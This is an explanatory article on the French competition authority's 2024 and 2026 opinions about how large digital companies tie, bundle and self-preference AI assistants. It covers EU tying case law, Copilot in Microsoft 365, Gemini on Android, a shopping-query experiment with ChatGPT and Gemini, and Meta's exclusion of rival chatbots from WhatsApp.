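# France's competition authority on the integration, bundling and self-preferencing of AI models

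## The two opinions and why access to users matters

The Autorité de la concurrence, France's independent competition authority, penalises companies for breaking competition law, reviews mergers and advises the government. Since 2024 it has published two opinions on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and other services that produce text, images or computer code on request. Both discuss how Google, Microsoft, Meta and other large digital companies are building AI models and assistants into products that people already use, such as phones, office software and messaging services. Users may well find this convenient, but the Autorité worries that such a company could win users for its assistant because it owns the phone's operating system or the office suite, even where a rival's assistant is better.

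### What a sector opinion is

French law lets the Autorité issue an opinion on any competition question on its own initiative. The Autorité must make the opinion public and may recommend measures to the economy minister or the minister responsible for the sector (French Business Law, *Article L462-4 of the French Commercial code*).

Neither opinion contains a finding that any company broke the law. In *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), the later of the two and the "2026 opinion" from here on, the Autorité states that it does not set out to classify anyone's conduct under Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union or their French counterparts. Article 101 prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, meaning market power great enough for a company to act largely independently of its competitors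 and customers. To penalise a company for abuse, the Autorité would have to bring a case against it, show that it dominates a defined market and prove that its conduct was abusive. It does none of this in an opinion, so when it writes that a practice "could" shut out rivals, it is giving a warning.

The Autorité opened its first inquiry in February 2024 and adopted the result, *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024), on 28 June. Around 40 companies and other stakeholders, and 10 associations, answered its public consultation. The opinion concentrates on the upstream part of the sector, where models are made, and on the chips, computing power, data and skilled staff this requires. The Autorité wrote that it addressed practices downstream, where companies deal with the end consumer, "only incidentally". It named two risks there, tying and self-preferencing, and gave each a short paragraph in the summary.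 Tying means supplying a product only on condition that the customer also takes another. Self-preferencing means treating one's own service better than rivals' on a platform one controls.

The second inquiry took up what the first had not covered. The Autorité announced it on 9 January in a press release, *Agents conversationnels* (2026), and said it would look especially closely at assistants built into existing services because dominant companies operate them. The consultation ran from 29 January to 6 March 2026 and drew about forty responses. The Autorité also held interviews and consulted foreign competition authorities, and it adopted the opinion on 17 July. The opinion uses "AI agent" broadly, to cover both assistants that converse with a user and tools that carry out tasks on their own.

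One exclusion matters. The Autorité left the relation between AI agents and search engines out of the 2026 opinion. For a study of integration this is a large gap, because Google has built AI-written summaries and a conversational mode into the search engine itself. (Neither was available in France when the opinion appeared, though Google had announced both for that summer.)

Much of the evidence in both opinions consists of consultation responses, which the Autorité usually quotes without naming the respondent. Readers therefore often cannot take a respondent's interests into account, such as a Microsoft competitor's incentive to call Microsoft's advantages insurmountable. Only a few respondents publish their own submissions, including the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that commented on the integration of AI into digital ecosystems.

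### From a model to a product

Perplexity, an AI search assistant, illustrates how the supply chain works. At the top, Nvidia and a few other companies design chips that can perform thousands of calculations in parallel. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Anthropic, an American AI company that has partnerships with Amazon and Google, trains the Claude foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can serve many applications. Anthropic sells access to them through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Customers can also reach Claude through a "model as a service" (MaaS) marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that offers many developers' models.

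Perplexity buys access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It sends them its users' questions, adds a live web search and shows the sources with the answer. It has signed an agreement with Samsung to integrate its assistant on Samsung phones. The phone's owner sees only the last of the four or five companies in this supply chain.

Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models, offers the Gemini assistant and controls Android, the operating system on which the assistant can come preinstalled. Economists call this vertical integration. In 2024 the Autorité found that two companies, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft, were active along the entire AI supply chain, Microsoft largely thanks to its partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It found Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia only at certain layers. These companies are also conglomerates, with strong positions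 in neighbouring markets such as office software, online advertising or messaging.

The Autorité cited the EU Court of Justice's 1996 *Tetra Pak* judgment, under which a company that dominates one market can commit an abuse whose effects appear in a neighbouring market, if the two are closely enough related and special circumstances justify finding an abuse there. A company could therefore be liable for its conduct towards rival AI agents without dominating the market for agents. Someone would still have to show that it dominates a related market, and in 2024 the Autorité thought it premature to define the relevant markets or settle who held power in them. It suggested that analysing whole ecosystems might sometimes make more sense than analysing each market separately.

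### Easy to launch, hard to grow

The 2026 opinion bases its concerns about integration on the difference between launching an agent and making it grow. To launch one, a company can train its own model, pay to use another company's through an API, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. The expense of training is as daunting as it was in 2024, but the other two options avoid most of it. Companies also have many models to choose from, with more than 100 on Amazon Bedrock and more than 200 on Google's equivalent. Even Apple and Amazon use other companies' models in their assistants, although both presumably have the means to rely on their own.

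A company that rents a model through an API depends on its supplier, which controls the model's performance, updates and price, and often competes with its own customers. Governments can also interfere. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its leading models, and lifted the restriction some weeks later. An open-weight model gives its user more freedom, but the Autorité believes it may not stay competitive for long. Despite these risks, a small company can still put a decent agent on the market.

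Finding users for the agent is much harder, and the established companies start far ahead. More than seven in ten French smartphone owners use Android, and Meta's WhatsApp has about 3 billion users worldwide. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft can put its Copilot assistant into Word and Excel, and Meta can offer Meta AI inside WhatsApp conversations. People who use these products come across the agent without changing their habits.

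Use then improves the agent, because the company learns what people ask and how satisfied they are with the answers, and adjusts the agent accordingly. These improvements attract more use. The Autorité reasons that this loop can improve a widely distributed agent regardless of how its underlying model compares with the alternatives. A newcomer has to spend heavily to match a mature ecosystem, and must also earn trust that the incumbent already has. The Autorité supposes, for example, that someone who works all day in Microsoft's office suite will tend to trust Copilot.

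In 2024 the Autorité had reached a similar conclusion by looking at costs. Training a model is a large fixed expense, which a company with many users can spread more thinly. Such a company can also adapt the same model to many products at modest extra cost, and fund the work with profits from other businesses, such as cloud services. But the Autorité added that scale seemed to matter less downstream, because every answer an AI agent gives uses computing power and costs money, whereas a social network can add a million users almost for free. Even so, these running costs favour companies that can afford to serve millions of non-paying users.

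Every respondent to the 2026 consultation called access to users crucial. Their agreement is some evidence that it is, given that Google and OpenAI both took part in the proceedings. However, the figures for Android and WhatsApp show only how many people an agent could reach. In its discussion of access to users, the Autorité does not estimate how many of those people start using the agent, or how many would have chosen a different one if it had not been put in front of them.

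### OpenAI and Anthropic as counter-examples

The Autorité itself raises an objection to the idea that access to an ecosystem decides who grows. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world sector in May 2026, but of the three only Google owns an operating system, an office suite or anything comparable.

The 84% needs some unpacking first. It comes from Sensor Tower (2026), a market-data company, whose "True Audience" share counts unique users of an agent across its mobile app and website. Digital Today gives the components:

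| Agent (company) | Share, end of May 2026 | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 46.4% | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | 27.7% | 662 million |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 10.3% | 245 million |

For each agent, dividing the number of users by the share gives a total of roughly 2.4 billion. The share therefore appears to be the agent's users divided by the sum of all agents' users, in which a person who uses two agents counts twice.

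The ranking depends on the measure. Sensor Tower's top three assistant apps by time spent in early 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese agent DeepSeek, which together accounted for nearly 90% of that time. A share of users also does not equal a share of revenue. Claude has the highest rate of paying users in the field, at 13%, according to Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026).

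A worse problem for the question of integration is that a count of app and website users seems likely to miss a person who uses Copilot inside Word or Meta AI inside a WhatsApp chat, since that person opens neither the agent's own app nor its site. This may partly explain why Digital Today puts Meta AI below 5%, a strikingly low figure for a company with Meta's reach. Google's own count for Gemini in May 2026, more than 900 million monthly users, is also well above Sensor Tower's. The 84% is a reasonable guide to which agents people seek out, but a much weaker one to how well integration works.

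Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than quirks of measurement could explain. In France, the audience-research company Médiamétrie counted 21.6 million visitors to ChatGPT in September 2025, compared with 2.8 million for Gemini and 1 million for Copilot.

OpenAI had the advantage of being first. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people adopted it before there were many alternatives. The company still distributes ChatGPT to users mainly by itself, but it has also had help from an ecosystem of partners. In its early years, OpenAI relied mostly on Microsoft for computing power and for sales channels to businesses, and only later added Amazon's cloud. Apple also connected ChatGPT to its voice assistant, Siri.

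Anthropic instead focused on professional users and on reaching people through other companies' products. It built specialised tools such as Claude Code, for programmers. It also made Claude work with Slack and Microsoft 365, released an extension for Google's Chrome browser, and sold its models on the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its gains among paying business customers set off a "code red" in late 2025, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market*.

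Anthropic then had a stroke of luck that had little to do with distribution. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users boycotted OpenAI over a contract with the Pentagon, and Claude rose past ChatGPT in Apple's app store. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), an analysis for Sensor Tower, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in mid-March at about 200% above their average, and that Claude's US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

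These histories show that a company can reach hundreds of millions of people without owning an ecosystem, but not that it can do so without access to one. Anthropic grew partly through channels that were open to it but belonged to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which offer their own agents. Access by contract is also less secure than ownership. In early 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power the new version of Siri, the assistant to which OpenAI had connected ChatGPT. Gemini's growth fits the Autorité's account well, since Huang attributes it to integration with Android and distribution across Google's other services. The counter-examples therefore weaken the claim that ecosystem owners have an insurmountable lead, but not the narrower claim that an owner could do serious damage by closing its channels.

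Newcomers could also break in, according to the Autorité, because AI agents seem to lack direct network effects. A messaging service has these effects because it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. One person's use of ChatGPT brings no immediate benefit to another, so people can switch without waiting for others to do the same. Many people also use several agents, which free versions make easy. People with the ChatGPT app are 2.37 times more likely than the general public to use Claude, according to EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out*.

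The Autorité does consider indirect network effects real, and it describes two. The first is that a service improves with use, which in 2024 it had listed simply as a network effect. The second is that a larger audience attracts more companies offering services through the agent, along with software developers and advertisers, and their presence makes the agent more useful to its audience. Spotify and Booking.com, for example, already offer their services inside ChatGPT, so a user can ask for a song without leaving the conversation. The Autorité calls this development "platformisation", and most respondents thought that it had begun but was far from complete. If it continues, the sector will become harder to enter than it was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that don't own an ecosystem today could also gain, since OpenAI, which has the largest audience, is building one.

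## Tying, bundling and assistants included for free

The owner of a popular product can give its AI assistant a large audience by packaging the two together. With tying, customers cannot get the popular product (the tying product) without the assistant (the tied product), but they may still be able to get the assistant alone. If Microsoft sold Word only with Copilot, but let anyone use Copilot without Word, it would be tying Copilot to Word. In pure bundling, customers cannot get either product without the other. In mixed bundling, the company also sells the products separately but charges less for the package than for its parts.

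Adding a feature is different, because customers see only one product. Hardly anyone today would shop for a word processor without a spell-checker, although companies once sold spell-checkers as separate programs. An assistant that rewrites a paragraph inside Word looks much like such a feature. An assistant that answers questions on any subject competes with ChatGPT and Claude, which people seek out as separate products. Copilot does both, so Microsoft can describe it as a feature and its rivals can describe it as a separate product.

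### What worries the Autorité

In 2024 the Autorité feared that companies with strong positions in related markets would link sales of their products to their own AI tools. It cited Copilot and the AI-written summaries in Google's search engine. It was particularly concerned about smartphones. Google had recently made its Gemini app available on more Android phones, and Samsung had announced a long-term collaboration to bring Google Cloud's generative AI to its own customers. The Autorité thought that such practices could "permanently consolidate the generative AI sector around already dominant digital companies".

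These examples differ. Samsung is an independent manufacturer, and its choice of Google as a supplier is tying only if Google required that choice as a condition of providing something else Samsung needed.

The 2026 opinion defines the risk more exactly. The Autorité now sees it arising when a company dominates the market for a service and builds its agent into that service so systematically that users cannot have one without the other. Several respondents feared this would happen with office suites. Another expected large platforms to bundle agents with cloud services, advertising tools and online marketplaces, which would leave advertisers with fewer suppliers to choose from. Competition authorities know these practices well from other digital sectors, but the Autorité is concerned that they now threaten a young sector where competition could still work better. The opinion does not apply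 the legal test for tying to Copilot or Gemini.

### How EU courts test tying

The test comes from two cases. In 2007 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld a decision that Microsoft had abused its dominance by selling Windows only with its media player built in. In *Google Android*, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly because a phone manufacturer that wanted a licence for the Play Store, Google's app store, also had to preinstall the Google Search app and the Chrome browser. The General Court cut the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026, fifteen days before the Autorité adopted its second opinion. The final ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) in case C-738/22 P, leaves a five-part test in place:

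1. The company dominates the market for the tying product.
2. The tying product and the tied product are distinct.
3. Customers have no choice to obtain the tying product without the tied one.
4. The practice is capable of excluding rivals or hindering their growth.
5. The practice has no objective justification.

The authority must prove the first four points, while the company must prove any justification.

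In *Microsoft*, the General Court used customer demand to decide whether products were distinct. Some customers wanted Microsoft's operating system with another company's media player, so the two were separate products even though Microsoft had designed them as one.

The court also rejected the argument that the tie was harmless because users paid nothing extra for the player and could ignore it. It was enough that nobody could get Windows without the player. Similarly, Google let manufacturers install a rival search app next to its own, but they could not get the Play Store without Google's search app. The owner of an AI assistant therefore has no automatic defence just because the assistant is free and nobody has to use it.

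Exclusion was the most disputed point in *Google Android*. The Commission relied on "status quo bias", people's tendency to use whatever is already on their phone. It found that in 2016 Android users made more than 95% of their searches through Google, whereas users of Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, made fewer than 25% of theirs through Google. Google replied that anyone could download a rival app for free, and that people stayed with Google because it was better. The courts agreed that downloads could in principle offset preinstallation, but found that too few people downloaded rival apps. The Court of Justice held that once the Commission had shown that preinstallation distorted users' choices, it did not have to work out how much of Google's success was due to quality. Google had to prove that quality explained the figures, and had not done so.

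The courts also considered agreements under which Google paid manufacturers and network operators a share of its revenue if they installed no rival search service. Between 2011 and 2016, these agreements covered more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area. On those devices, the freedom to add a rival was only theoretical. The General Court had annulled the finding that some of these agreements were themselves abusive, but the Court of Justice allowed them to be considered as context.

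Finally, Google argued that the Commission should have shown that preinstallation could exclude a hypothetical rival as efficient as Google. The Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that such an analysis makes no sense where high barriers and network effects make it practically impossible for such a rival to emerge. It added that tying in principle departs from "competition on the merits", meaning competition through better or cheaper products, but that an authority still needs specific evidence that the practice can exclude rivals. *Google Android, the Final Chapter* (Batchelor, Terra and Leshev, 2026), a note for the law firm Skadden, predicts that the ruling will make abuse easier to prove.

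It may lower the bar less for AI assistants than for search. The courts examined years of observed effects in markets that were very hard to enter. The Autorité itself has found that agents are fairly easy to launch and seem to lack direct network effects. A company accused of tying an assistant would surely cite those findings and argue that the authority must consider equally efficient rivals after all.

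### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft's dominance in office software looks provable. In 2024 the Commission took the preliminary view that Microsoft dominated the market for online office applications for professionals and that it had tied Teams, its chat and video-meeting app, to those applications. Microsoft settled the case in September 2025 by committing to sell its suites without Teams at a lower price.

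The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is examining Microsoft too. In October 2026 it proposed to give the company "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on Microsoft's conduct. According to Woollacott's (2026) *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, the proposal covers office suites and PC operating systems among other products, and the CMA plans to investigate how Microsoft bundles its software and whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. The status is not a finding of dominance under EU law, and the CMA (2026) stressed when it opened the investigation that designation does not assume wrongdoing. A final decision is due in February 2027, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*.

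Copilot and the office suite also look like distinct products, at least for general question-answering, because many people who write in Word ask their questions in ChatGPT or Claude.

The hardest point to prove is that customers have no choice. Microsoft has offered personal and family subscribers a cheaper "Classic" plan that keeps Word and Excel but leaves out Copilot, which makes the offer mixed bundling rather than a tie. But the plan is of little use to customers who don't know about it. The CMA opened a separate investigation in July 2026 into whether Microsoft misled customers by obscuring the Classic plan when it added Copilot and raised prices, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. Italy's competition authority had opened an inquiry into the transparency of similar price rises in June, according to The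 Munich Eye's *Italian Competition Authority Investigates Microsoft 365 Price Transparency*.

Both are consumer-protection cases, and neither authority needs to show harm to Copilot's rivals. But proof that Microsoft hid the cheaper plan would help someone bringing a tying case. The Commission has already given little weight to a choice that was hard for users to make. ICLE notes that when the Commission found Meta had tied its classified-ads service, Marketplace, to Facebook, users could adjust some settings, but only through several complicated steps.

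An authority would also need data on how people use Copilot inside Word, because the package may have changed these users' behaviour. The published audience figures probably leave this use out.

### Gemini on Android phones

Dominance should be easier to establish with Gemini, because the courts have already upheld the finding that Google dominated the worldwide market (excluding China) for Android app stores. An authority would have to show that Google is still dominant, but most French smartphones still run on Android. Gemini also has its own app and website, and people choose between it and other assistants on the same phone. Google could answer that phones have come with a voice assistant for over a decade, but that hardly proves that customers want the assistant and the app store from the same company.

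Whether Google ties Gemini to the Play Store depends on its contracts with phone manufacturers. If they can leave Gemini out without losing the Play Store, Google is not tying in the way it did with search. The Autorité writes that Gemini "can" come preinstalled by default, which does not mean that manufacturers must install it. Samsung's decision to put Perplexity's assistant on its phones does not show that it could leave Gemini out, since Google also let manufacturers add rival search apps when it tied its own. In September 2025 the American judge in the search monopoly case decided to bar Google from making a Play Store licence conditional on installing Gemini. That order does not apply in Europe, but it shows that the judge took the possibility of such a condition seriously.

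An authority can resolve this by reading the contracts, but it would find exclusion much harder to prove. In search, the Commission could point to free rival apps that few people downloaded. But hundreds of millions of people have sought out ChatGPT, which in May 2026 still had far more users than Gemini. Google would argue that preinstallation cannot be very powerful if the market leader does so well without it.

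This argument is good but incomplete. The authority only has to show that the practice can exclude rivals or hinder their growth, and Huang attributes Gemini's growth in users partly to its integration with Android. Preinstallation may also harm an unknown newcomer more than a well-known assistant like ChatGPT. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how often people install other assistants on similar phones with and without Gemini preinstalled, much as the Commission compared Android with Windows phones.

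### Free now, expensive later

The Autorité is also concerned about future prices. Companies often include an assistant in existing software for free or for very little. If competition then weakened permanently, they could sell the assistant separately for much more, because customers would have no good alternative. The Autorité suggests that this could sometimes resemble predatory pricing, in which a dominant company sells at a loss to drive out competitors. Several respondents added that free inclusion can make it unprofitable for independent companies to invest in rival agents.

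An authority would test the free phase, so it could act before any price rise. The later high price would be how the company recovered its losses and would not itself be predatory. The Court of Justice held in *France Télécom* in 2009 that an authority does not have to prove that the company could recover them. Under *Tetra Pak*, which concerned below-cost sales, Microsoft would not necessarily have to dominate the market for assistants either.

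Under the Court of Justice's 1991 *AKZO* judgment, courts presume an abuse if a dominant company's price is below its average variable cost, meaning the costs per unit that vary with output. If the price covers average variable cost but not average total cost, which also includes fixed costs, the authority must prove that the company planned to eliminate a competitor.

This makes a free assistant more suspect than ordinary free software. Another copy of a media player costs almost nothing to supply, so giving it away need not mean a loss on each copy, whereas an assistant uses computing power every time it answers. A study by the consultancy EY, which the Autorité cites, put the cost of an answer at 4 US cents in 2023 and the average cost of having an agent organise a complex task at $1.20 in 2026. One respondent called free inclusion an exclusionary strategy because the price was far below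 the "real and massive" cost of developing AI. The cost of running the assistant would make a stronger case, because development is mostly a fixed cost and counts only towards average total cost.

When an assistant is sold in a package with a suite, its price is the extra amount customers pay over the price of the suite alone. In its 2009 guidance, the Commission proposed comparing this amount with the extra cost of including the product. In an invented example, a company sells its suite alone for €20 a month, and serving the assistant costs the company, or an equally efficient rival, €5 per user.

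| | Small supplement | Large supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Suite alone | €20 | €20 |
| Suite with assistant | €22 | €27 |
| Implied price of the assistant | €2 | €7 |
| Rival's cost per user | €5 | €5 |
| Rival's result if it matches the implied price | loses €3 | earns €2 |

With the small supplement, a customer who already needs the suite will pay a rival no more than €2 for an equally good assistant. At that price, the rival loses €3 on each such customer, even though it is no less efficient. With the large supplement, the rival can undercut the package and still cover its costs.

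Real packages are harder to judge because many subscribers never use the assistant. If only two in five use it, the average cost falls to €2 per subscriber, which the small supplement covers. A specialist rival sells mainly to people who will use its assistant, so its cost stays close to €5 per subscriber. The package would then pass the price test even though the rival could not match it. If the company sells the suite only with the assistant, there is no supplement to measure. An authority would do better to treat that case as tying, which does not always require a price test, as *Google Android* shows.

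Microsoft's recent conduct also only partly fits the description of an assistant included for free, because Microsoft raised consumer prices when it added Copilot. Microsoft holds the figures needed to determine whether the increase covers the cost of running Copilot.

A later price rise would not prove that competitors had been driven out, either. Anthropic, which has no office suite to bundle Claude with, began charging its business subscribers by usage in April 2026, and some companies found that changes of this kind could double or triple their bills. The Autorité accepts that rising computing costs can justify such a change, but adds that luring companies in with a low price and raising it once they have built an agent into their work could be abusive. To tell a justified rise from an abusive one, an authority would need evidence of what the supplier knew and intended when it set the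 first price.

### The case for integration

The Autorité accepts that integration can benefit users by saving them the time it takes to switch between applications. Respondents mentioned dedicated buttons and direct access to files in an office suite. Users also benefit from low prices for as long as they last. In the illustration, a user pays €2 for a service that costs €5.

In a tying case, the company could offer these benefits as a justification, but would have to prove them. They are a strong reason to offer an integrated assistant, but a much weaker reason to refuse to sell the suite without one, because people who value the integration could still buy the integrated version. To justify that refusal, a company would need some further reason, such as a security risk or a serious cost of maintaining two versions.

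ICLE, a non-profit body, accepts that existing competition law can deal with tied assistants, but argues that authorities should not presume that a strong position in messaging or office software will carry over into AI. It says they should ask whether rivals can offset preinstallation through other distribution channels, better products or innovation. It points out that new AI companies continue to enter the market and attract investment, that services are increasingly specialised, and that access to proprietary data may be becoming less important.

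Under *Google Android*, a rival's theoretical ability to offset preinstallation does not rebut evidence that users' choices are distorted. But ChatGPT and Claude have actually grown, which supports ICLE's view that exclusion has to be demonstrated for assistants rather than inferred from search. Investment in OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence, because investors may be backing them for their existing size. It does little to show whether a new company could sell an assistant to people who already have one in Word.

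ICLE also warns that intervening too early can distort a market as surely as intervening too late. A mistaken early intervention against a free assistant would immediately deprive users of a cheap and useful service. But delay can also do harm. The complaint that led to *Google Android* reached the Commission in March 2013, and the final ruling came more than thirteen years later. If cases about assistants take as long, the market will have settled well before the courts rule, unless authorities impose interim measures, as the Commission did on Meta over access to WhatsApp in June 2026.

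## Self-preferencing and lock-in

A company that sells its assistant separately from its other products avoids a tying case, but it can still favor that assistant over its rivals'. For example, the owner of an operating system can put other companies' AI agents at a disadvantage by reserving certain phone functions for its own. Self-preferencing can also occur in an agent's answers. If Gemini recommended Google's services over better ones, that would hurt retailers, hotels and websites.

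### What an authority must prove

The leading case is *Google Shopping*, which the 2026 opinion cites without discussing. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google displayed that service in a prominent box with pictures and prices, while its algorithms tended to push competing services down to later pages that few people saw. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024.

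Under the Court's ruling, an authority has to show that a dominant company's favouring of its own service, in the particular circumstances, departs from competition on the merits and can restrict competition. The Court did not hold that such a company must always treat rivals as well as itself. In Google's case, comparison services depended heavily on visitors from its search engine and could not effectively replace those they lost, and people mostly clicked on the first few results. The Commission did not have to prove that Google's results were indispensable to its rivals. That much stricter condition can apply when a company refuses access outright, whereas Google let rivals into its results but treated them worse.

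### Wake words, sensors and notifications

Respondents to the 2026 consultation complained that agents built into phones have privileged access to the operating system. They cited wake words (the spoken phrases that start an assistant) and wider access to sensors and notifications. The Autorité considers that this could amount to self-preferencing if competitors cannot get comparable conditions.

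Such access matters more for some uses of an agent than for others. Someone typing a question can open ChatGPT with a tap, but a driver can hardly use an assistant without a wake word. An authority would need evidence of how much the access matters for a given use to show that self-preferencing can restrict competition.

The Autorité also found signs of openness. Perplexity's assistant has its own wake word, "Hey Plex", on Samsung phones, and in March 2026 the press reported that Apple planned to open Siri to AI services other than OpenAI's. The Samsung example shows that an Android phone can have a rival's wake word, but not that Google would grant one on other manufacturers' phones.

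### Favouring services in an agent's answers

A company could use its agent to send people to its own services or its commercial partners' services. It could also refuse to admit a competitor's app to the agent, impose restrictive conditions on the app, or admit apps only from companies it does not compete with. The Autorité suggests that clear admission criteria and published technical documentation would reduce these risks.

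Being left out of an agent's answer may hurt a retailer more than ranking low in a search engine. The first page of search results typically has ten links, whereas an agent shows a handful of offers, and its publisher decides how many. Users see more only if they think to ask. Many respondents told the Autorité that they struggled to understand how agents choose what to show, and one online retailer wanted a way to contest the ranking. OpenAI states that the system that displays advertisements in ChatGPT is separate from the one that writes the answers, and another company said the same of its own agent, but the inquiry received no similar assurance about partnerships.

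Even so, an authority would struggle to bring a case like *Google Shopping* against an agent today, because less than 5% of traffic to French shopping sites comes from agents. In the first half of 2024, about 48% of traffic was direct and 39% came from unpaid search results, so a retailer that an agent leaves out can still reach most of its customers. Some respondents expect the agents' share to approach 25% by 2030, and those visitors would be much harder to replace. If an agent favoured a partner rather than its owner's service, the authority would instead have to argue that the discrimination put other trading partners at a competitive disadvantage.

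### The shopping experiment

The Autorité ran an experiment to see where agents look for shopping advice. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 purchase questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and accommodation. In another 200 follow-up questions on electronics and appliances, it asked for priced offers from French retailers. It generated the questions automatically, checked them by hand and sent them through the agents' APIs with web search switched on. The table lists the sites each agent consulted most and the number of questions for which it consulted each site.

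| Agent | Purchase questions (350) | Follow-up questions (200) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Reddit 306, Wikipedia 112, TechRadar 80 | Reddit 171, Darty 68, Fnac 53, Wikipedia 53 |
| Gemini | YouTube 68, Cdiscount 66, Les Numériques 52 | Idealo 174, Cdiscount 125, Fnac 99 |

The Autorité says ChatGPT consulted Reddit, a discussion site, for 49% of the follow-up questions, but the correct share is 85.5%. The Autorité apparently divided by 350. ChatGPT cited Reddit only twice for the purchase questions and never for the follow-ups, so a user who checked the cited sources would have had almost no sign that ChatGPT had consulted it. For Gemini, the API returned only the sites consulted.

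Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, for 68 of the purchase questions, while ChatGPT did so for only 30. Of all the results, this gap looks most like self-preferencing. But YouTube has many product reviews, and ChatGPT often searched in English for questions asked in French, so the two agents were not choosing from the same results. For questions about prices, Gemini most often consulted Idealo, a price-comparison site that competes with Google's own service.

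The experiment shows which sites the agents consulted and, for ChatGPT, cited. It cannot establish self-preferencing, because the Autorité did not test whether an agent benefited its owner by passing over better sources or offers. The Autorité warns that the results have no statistical significance and do not amount to findings. It adds that the agents may behave differently on their own websites and apps, and that Gemini's website seems to include more Google services than the API. The website would therefore be a better place to test for self-preferencing.

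### Why a built-in agent can do more

Lock-in arises when technical, contractual or data obstacles make it difficult or expensive to switch services or connect a rival one. Microsoft told the Autorité that competing agents can connect to its products through documented APIs, add-ins and other ways to access data. Several companies in the sector objected that a connected agent may not have the same access, integrate as deeply or work as simply as the built-in one.

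If an employee asks an agent to move a meeting and send everyone the latest budget, the agent has to read the calendar, find the right file, check who may see it and write an email. The office suite's own agent often has direct access to all of these functions. An outside agent needs permission for each, must use the data formats the suite's owner prescribes, and may be blocked from some functions entirely. The owner can also impose rate limits, which cap the number of requests an agent can send in a given period. Because a single task can require many requests, a low limit can stop the agent before it finishes.

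Some of these difficulties have technical rather than anticompetitive causes. One respondent said the industry is far from working out how users can safely delegate permissions to an agent, a serious problem for email and databases. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed to connect AI models to other software, changes often, and connections to remote servers can be unstable.

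Respondents also made complaints that are harder to explain away. They accused established companies of degrading their APIs and adding "deliberate friction" to discourage people from using alternative assistants. One said that a large platform had set up technical barriers around services that collect location data. The Autorité does not name the platform or measure the difference between built-in and connected agents, so these remain allegations. An authority could test them by checking whether a platform owner's agent has to use the same interfaces, under the same limits, as other companies' agents.

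### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta went further and banned rival agents from WhatsApp. Until January 2026, people could use WhatsApp to talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, according to the EU's competition commissioner (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The companies behind these assistants used the WhatsApp Business Solution, a service for businesses to exchange messages with customers.

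On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that shut out providers whose primary service was AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. The terms were due to take full effect on 15 January 2026. A travel agency could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT, which left users with Meta AI.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, which it thought could limit market access and technical development in AI chatbot services, harming consumers. The Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In February 2026 it told Meta that it was considering interim measures. It can impose these before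 proving an infringement if one appears likely at first sight and delay could cause serious and irreparable harm to competition.

Meta then tried to settle the matter by charging for access. It introduced the fee on 4 March, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026). PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that in April the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban, and extended its case to Italy. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026).

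This did not satisfy the Commission. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the terms that had applied before 15 October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had five working days to comply. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

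Meta replied that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that many European businesses pay for, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI could presumably afford a fee, but the order also protects companies as small as Luzia. The old terms did not give AI companies a special discount. They included free "service messages", which are a business's replies to someone who has written to it first, and almost everything an assistant sends is such a reply. Ribera said that competitors could not sustain Meta's fee, but gave no figures.

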